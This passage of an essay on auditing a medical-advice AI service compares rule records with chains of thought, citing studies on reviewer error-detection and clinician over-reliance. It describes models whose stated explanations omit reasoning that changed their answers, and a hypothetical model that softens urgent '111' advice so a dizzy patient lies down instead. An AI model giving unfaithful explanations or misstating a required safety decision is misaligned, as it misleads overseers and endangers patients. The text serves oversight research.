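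The investigator can test this by editing the chain. Suppose the model tells the patient to carry on in 40 of 50 runs with the original sentence, and in 38 of 50 when the sentence is changed to call for urgent assessment. The sentence then made little difference. If deleting the patient's remark about "only catching up" reduces the count to 12 of 50, that remark is a better explanation. The evidence for this finding comes from the experiments, and the investigator used the chain only to decide what to try. The finding also describes how the model behaves over many runs, which may differ from what happened in the original run.

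Asking the model to explain its reply adds little. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into the reasoning of three models, so that each model processed the text as its own. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the answers. But when the models were asked why their answers had changed, their explanations left out the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

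The developers could correct the fault by adding an instruction that dizziness after an extra dose needs urgent advice. They would then have to retest the whole system.

### The argument for rule records

The argument that rule records give better oversight than chains of thought has four premises:

1. The record determines the decision.
2. The facts in the record are true.
3. The rules cover the danger.
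4. Reviewers can use the record to find errors.

Each needs some qualification.

### Does the record determine the decision?

A rule record accurately explains a reply if the system computed the decision from the stored facts. If a program wrote the record afterwards to fit a reply that a model had already chosen, the record would be no better than an invented explanation. A service can guard against this by recomputing every logged decision overnight and raising an alert for any mismatch or any reply without a record.

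But the reply a patient reads can misstate the rules' decision. Suppose the extractor had recorded the dizziness and the rules had returned "call NHS 111 now", but a language model then wrote, "Dizziness like this usually passes if you lie down. You can call 111 now if you're still worried." The patient lies down and doesn't call. An investigator who looked only at the rule record would find nothing wrong, because the recorded facts are right and the correct rule fired. A check that looks for "111" in the reply would also pass.

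Fixed text for urgent advice prevents this, because the decision then determines the exact words. Where free wording is necessary, the log must include the reply, and someone has to judge whether it conveys the decision. The team could add a fact such as "reply makes urgent help optional", but a language model would have to extract it and might get it wrong. The chain of thought of the model that worded the reply could offer a clue, such as a remark that the patient sounded anxious and needed calming.

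### Are the facts true?

Lyu and Rahmani treat checking the rules and checking the facts as separate tasks because a language model extracts most of the facts.

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, the rule layer let through a reply containing a numeric target it should have blocked, because the extractor had wrongly recorded that there was none. The researchers could trace the miss to that one incorrect fact, but they found it only because the language-model judge had flagged the reply and one of them had reviewed a sample of the judge's alerts. Three other numeric targets got past both the rule layer and the judge.

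Oversight can work even when some recorded facts are false, as long as reviewers can find them. Anyone with the patient's messages can check an entry such as "symptom: no" without knowing how the model works. A reviewer can check a chain of thought's claims about the patient in the same way, but can't tell from the messages whether those claims produced the advice. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which depends on someone regularly comparing records with messages, including records that raised no alarm.

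### Do the rules cover the danger?

No set of rules covers every danger, as Lyu and colleagues accept about their own four checks.

Suppose the dizzy patient adds that they are about to drive their grandchildren home. The system extracts every listed fact correctly and sends the fixed advice to call 111. Because driving is not a listed fact, the reply has no warning about it, and the rule record contains no sign that anything is missing. Now suppose a language model writes a short introduction to the fixed advice, and writes in its chain of thought that driving while dizzy is dangerous but that its instructions allow only approved advice. A reviewer who reads this learns that the service needs a rule about driving.

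This example is hypothetical, but the experiments with inserted reasoning show that chains can affect answers, and monitors that read chains often detect more than monitors that see only the replies. The patient's message also mentions the driving, so a careful reader could find the gap without the chain. A service with thousands of conversations a day can't have people read them all, but it can search the chains for remarks about danger. If the search finds nothing, the rules may still have gaps, because the model may have missed the danger or not written it down.

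The third premise is therefore not true in general, and chains of thought are most useful here. Once a chain has revealed a gap, clinicians can write a rule that applies to every later patient whose message the extractor reads correctly.

### Can reviewers use the record?

Since nobody has tested rule records with independent auditors, the available evidence is about other kinds of explanation, and it is mixed.

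People can find an obvious mistake in a short chain of thought. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, factual and logic problems to 50 people at a university. The researchers planted one error in some of the examples and presented the reasoning in six formats.

| Format | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning | People who preferred it |
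|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Problem split into smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Plan followed by solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |

The most popular format was among the worst for finding errors, so a service shouldn't choose a format for its records by asking reviewers which they prefer. Each of these percentages is based on fewer than 50 judgements, and the chains averaged only about four steps. Longer chains are harder to check. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who examined long chains described them as repetitive and poorly organised, and several could not connect premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself.

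Readers are worse at noticing missing steps in a chain of thought than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 online workers each read one explanation of a moral judgement about a picture. The workers reported an error in 69.0% of explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39%. Omissions were also the most common flaw in unedited chains from six models.

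This matters for the dizzy patient because a chain of thought could leave out the dizziness. A rule record has a field for symptoms, and a "no" there prompts the reviewer to check the message. The record gives no such prompt for facts that have no field.

Readers are also poor at working out how one step led to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 graduates 50 questions about chains of thought for simple arithmetic. Participants had to pick which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The test was demanding, because the influential sentence could be a filler phrase such as "let me break this down". An investigator may care only about what changed the final advice, but the result is still a good reason not to attribute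 a reply to a particular step just from reading the chain.

Clinicians given explanations don't reliably catch errors either. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's answers led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

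The citations helped most when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had initially been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The doctors judged whether a citation supported the AI's answer, so those already inclined to believe the AI may have been more likely to say that it did. A rule record with a rule number and a clinician's approval could make a wrong decision more convincing in the same way.

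Other studies have found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 working as an agent with a non-agentic version. Doctors distrusted correct output far less often with the agent (4.6% against 52.9%), but they trusted wrong output almost as often (23.9% against 27.4%).

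Checking a rule record should be easier than these tasks, because the reviewer only has to compare a short list of facts with a conversation, but nobody has shown that it is. To test this directly, researchers could plant wrong facts, missing rules and harmful wording in stored conversations, then randomly assign auditors to see the messages alone, with a rule record, with a chain of thought, or with both. They should measure errors found, false alarms and time. Each group would need about 150 independent reviews to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in errors found.

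### Using the two records together

| Ability | Rule record | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Exact for the decision, but not for fact extraction or free wording | Exact only if the service controls the model and hardware; otherwise a rate over many reruns |
| Attribute | Identifies the wrong fact or rule once someone compares it with the messages | Suggests causes that the investigator has to test |
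| Predict | Exact for any given facts, uncertain for new wording | Weak from one chain; many chains may reveal a pattern |
| Correct | Change a rule and replay the stored facts; retest extraction if that was at fault | Change the prompt or the training and retest the whole system |

For decisions the rules make, the rule record is better on all four counts. The chain of thought is most useful for what the rules don't control, namely freely generated wording and dangers nobody listed.

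An investigator should therefore begin with the patient's messages and write down what the advice should have been before opening either record. This gives the investigator an independent judgement, which may reduce the deference seen in the studies of doctors. The investigator should then recompute the decision, check the facts against the messages and compare the decision with the reply. The investigator may not need the chain of thought if these steps explain the fault, but otherwise it can suggest what to test.

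Reviewers who read chains of thought also need a consistent way to judge them. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose a five-point scale in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*. Reasoning scores low if it omits a decisive finding or a need to escalate, and errors that threaten safety are flagged separately. They have not yet tested whether different reviewers give the same scores.

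Patients should probably not see the chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that such text makes a system look like a competent thinker and encourages people to defer to it, even when they see only a summary. They did not test this in an experiment, but a dizzy patient could plausibly defer to a fluent account of why 10 mg is within the usual range.
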